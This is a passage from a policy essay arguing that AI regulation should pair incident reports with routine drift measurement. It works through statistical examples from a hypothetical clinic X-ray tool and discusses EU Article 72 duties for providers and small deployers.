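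Some people argue that regulators should ask only for incident reports. Reporting takes no effort while a system works well, and it concerns harm to people rather than a change in a statistic. Reports can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Users' complaints led Anthropic to the faults in Claude Code, and the late report on a child's head scan revealed that staff were relying on a tool that was not approved for children.

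But incident reports are a poor way to detect a change in an error rate. Suppose staff report one in every 100 of the X-ray tool's misses. They would file an average of 2.5 reports in five normal months and 4.5 during the five months of the gateway fault. Chance alone would produce four or more reports in about a quarter of normal five-month periods, so the rise would probably go unnoticed. The reports also don't include the number of scans, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

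A reporting rate of one in 100 is plausible. In 1986, the US Government Accountability Office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress later required hospitals to make some reports, so the share may have risen, but Nash and colleagues describe reporting of device incidents as inadequate. In Austin, bus drivers had reported no problems with Waymo's cars before the school district found 19 violations on camera. Rao and colleagues note that incident databases each use their own criteria, and a workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

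If a duty begins only when a company becomes aware of harm, the company also has a reason not to look for it. The "strategic ignorance" that Owens and colleagues suspect in hospitals would then be legally safer than monitoring. Article 72 reduces that advantage, because a provider that collects no data is already breaking the rule. Incident reports and routine measurement work best together, because reports reveal new kinds of failure and measurement shows how often known ones occur.

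### The burden on small deployers

A stronger objection is that small deployers see too few cases to measure drift. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day sees about one diseased scan a day. It would need about 105 labelled diseased scans to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 82%. Collecting them would take three and a half months if every scan got a reliable label, and nearly three years if only a tenth did. A law that required each clinic to prove that its tool still works would create a lot of paperwork but rarely show whether it does.

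The vendor can do better by pooling data. If 50 such clinics each labelled a tenth of their scans, they would reach 105 diseased cases in three weeks. This is a good reason to place the main duty on providers, as Article 72 does, and to require deployers to supply data. To reduce the burden on small companies, the EU's 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized providers use a simpler quality management system if they have no partner or linked companies.

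Each clinic still needs local checks, because pooled figures would hide a fault in its own gateway. The easiest checks need no new labels. The clinic can record the dates of its software updates, count missing scans and run a fixed reference set each month. A reference set with images from both makes of scanner could have revealed the month 10 fault the next time the clinic ran it. The vendor could supply the software for these checks, so a clinic without a data scientist would only have to read the result and know whom to call.
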